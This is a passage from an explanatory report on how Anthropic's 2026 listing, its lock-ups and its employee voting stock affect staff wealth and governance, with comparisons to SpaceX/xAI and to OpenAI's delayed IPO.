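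An employee who sells as much as possible at the first two opportunities still has more than half of this wealth in Anthropic until July, whichever price applies. The example leaves out new shares that will vest in the meantime.

These limits are percentages with no dollar cap, so they apply equally to large and small holdings. Someone with a million shares could sell 45% of them by early 2027 and raise about $54 million at the higher price. OpenAI's 2024 sale capped each person at $10 million.

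### What management still controls

The listing took several decisions about share sales away from Anthropic's management.

| | Tender offer at a private lab | Anthropic after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff can sell | Management decides | Yes, once the lock-up releases their shares |
| Price | Management and the buyers agree on it, often months in advance | Moves throughout the trading day |
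| Amount | Management sets a cap and may cut orders back | A percentage at each early release, then whatever the employee's plan specifies |
| Timing | Management picks the dates | Lock-up dates, then plans made 30 or 60 days ahead |

Staff who criticise the company have less to fear under this arrangement. In the earlier example of an OpenAI engineer deciding whether to sign a letter, the risk of being shut out of future sales made up nine-tenths of the financial cost of signing. A listed company can't easily shut one person out, because its lock-up applies to whole groups and staff can sell to anyone on the exchange. Companies often review employees' trading plans before they take effect, so Anthropic may still be able to delay an individual's sale, but blocking a critic's plan would be hard to justify if colleagues' plans went through.

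Listing may also change the rules for people who leave. The lock-up covers former employees, but the reports mention only staff when describing the trading-plan rule. If that rule stops applying when someone resigns, former employees will be able to sell more freely than current ones, which might give some staff a small extra reason to leave. Previously, OpenAI's former employees sold later than current staff and under a lower cap.

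A listing also removes the danger that a crisis will cancel a pending sale. If OpenAI had been listed in November 2023, its shares would probably have fallen sharply when the board dismissed Altman, but holders could still have sold any shares they were free to sell. Employees would have had no tender offer at an $86 billion valuation to save, but they would still have had a reason to want Altman back if they thought his return would raise the share price. They could have followed that price on unofficial markets over the weekend and on the exchange from Monday morning.

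### How news about safety moves the price

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks to make sure it was developed safely, and he called for more government oversight. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which added almost $1.5 million to the paper wealth of someone with 100,000 shares.

*Anthropic Aktie* reports that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. A news agency headline listed in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) also mentions the rise and the delay together. But there was other good news that Monday. The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indices, which leads index funds to buy the shares, and an analyst at GF Securities predicted strong revenue growth. Analysts at the bank Baird set a target price of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8%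 after volatile Nasdaq debut*. The delay may have helped the share price or limited its rise.

The episode is at least a reason not to assume that caution always costs staff money. Investors may have thought a six-week delay was worth accepting to avoid an accident, or that a company confident enough to wait must be ahead of its rivals. They could react very differently to a year-long delay.

Employees' wealth can also move with news about other labs. On 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed revenue targets, most AI stocks fell but Anthropic's rose 4.1%. Before the listing, Anthropic's staff would not have seen a new share price until the next funding round, and that price would also have reflected many other changes.

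Daily share prices could make disagreements within the company more personal. If a researcher publishes a warning and the shares drop 5% that afternoon, a colleague with $10 million of stock can see a $500,000 loss. The colleague may blame the researcher even if the whole market fell that day.

### Class E stock and the staff vote

Anthropic has also given employees a vote that does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Its Class E stock is for employees other than the co-founders and has no economic rights, so holders receive no dividends or sale proceeds. Anthropic wrote in its October registration statement that holders can vote "only on certain limited matters". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the class in similar terms but does not list the matters.

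In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report that Anthropic's staff stock would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. After reading Anthropic's registration statement, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body the company created to help keep it to its public mission.

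The trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, but those directors could. The founders' special class F share decides most other votes, including the election of the remaining directors. If thezvi is right, the staff vote probably concerns changes to the trust or its powers, for which the founders would need employees' support. The evidence here doesn't show exactly which decisions need a staff vote or how large a majority they require.

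OpenAI's staff had no such vote in November 2023 and had to threaten to resign. A formal vote would let employees oppose a decision without risking their jobs. It could also weaken the trust, because employees have a very large financial interest in the company and trustees are supposed to have none. If the trust's directors wanted to slow the company down and the share price would fall sharply as a result, the employees who could help overrule the trust would also have the most to lose financially.

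According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, and a majority normally decides. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among holders of ordinary voting shares, who include many employees.

The founders' power begins to phase out if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, and the company takes back the special share 450 days later. After that, the ordinary voting shares would decide most matters, and staff who had kept theirs would have more influence. The board would also switch to three-year terms, with about a third of the directors up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders would therefore need longer to replace the directors.

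### SpaceX and the staff of xAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns his AI lab, xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. When SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share, xAI staff who held SpaceX stock gained a public market for it. The stock's value depends on rockets and satellites as well as AI, so news about xAI's models should affect the wealth of xAI staff less than similar news about Anthropic's models affects the wealth of Anthropic staff.

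After SpaceX listed its shares, insiders had to wait until 6 August, two trading days after the company's first quarterly results, to sell any. They could then sell up to 20% of their eligible shares. Mint's *SpaceX's lockup expiry tomorrow could trigger record insider selling* (2026) explains that they could have sold another 10% if the shares had traded at least 30% above the offer price on five of the ten trading days before the results. The shares did not meet that condition.

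The share price fell during the wait, closing at a record low of $108.27 the day before the release, about half its June peak, according to Scripps News' *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here’s what to know*. If xAI's staff were under the same lock-up as other insiders, someone with $1 million of stock at the offer price could have sold a fifth of it on 6 August for about $170,000. An Anthropic employee with the same holding could have sold a tenth on the first day for about $117,000, without waiting eight weeks.

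SpaceX's shares rose about 6% on the day of the release, even though up to 911.5 million shares became available. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CNN that prices usually fall when lock-ups expire, but can rise if holders sell less than the market expected. Investors know the dates in advance, so some of the fall may come before the release, as may have happened at SpaceX.

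Musk cannot sell any SpaceX shares for 366 days, according to International Business Times Australia's *SpaceX Faces Another Insider Share Unlock*. He must wait longer than Anthropic's founders, who can transfer up to 29% of their shares after about six months.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI's staff were still waiting for a listing at the start of December 2026. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering a delay because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that by September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Its headline rules out market conditions as the cause, while *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) links the wait to concerns about safety.

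*OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, by Ryan, reports that in November Brockman would say only that OpenAI wanted to list "when we feel is the right time for us". Brockman also said he had never felt more confident in the company's work.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After investors showed less interest than it expected, the company lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had not completed the round by 1 December.

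Employee shares worth $10 million at the August buyback price would be worth about $16.4 million at the September target and $14.7 million at the lower one, before any dilution. Employees cannot sell at either price unless OpenAI lists or arranges another sale.

Even after a listing, staff might have to wait months to sell their shares. If OpenAI went public at the end of June 2027 with a traditional 180-day lock-up, its staff could not sell on the exchange until late December. An early release like Anthropic's would shorten the wait, but OpenAI and its banks would have to agree to it.
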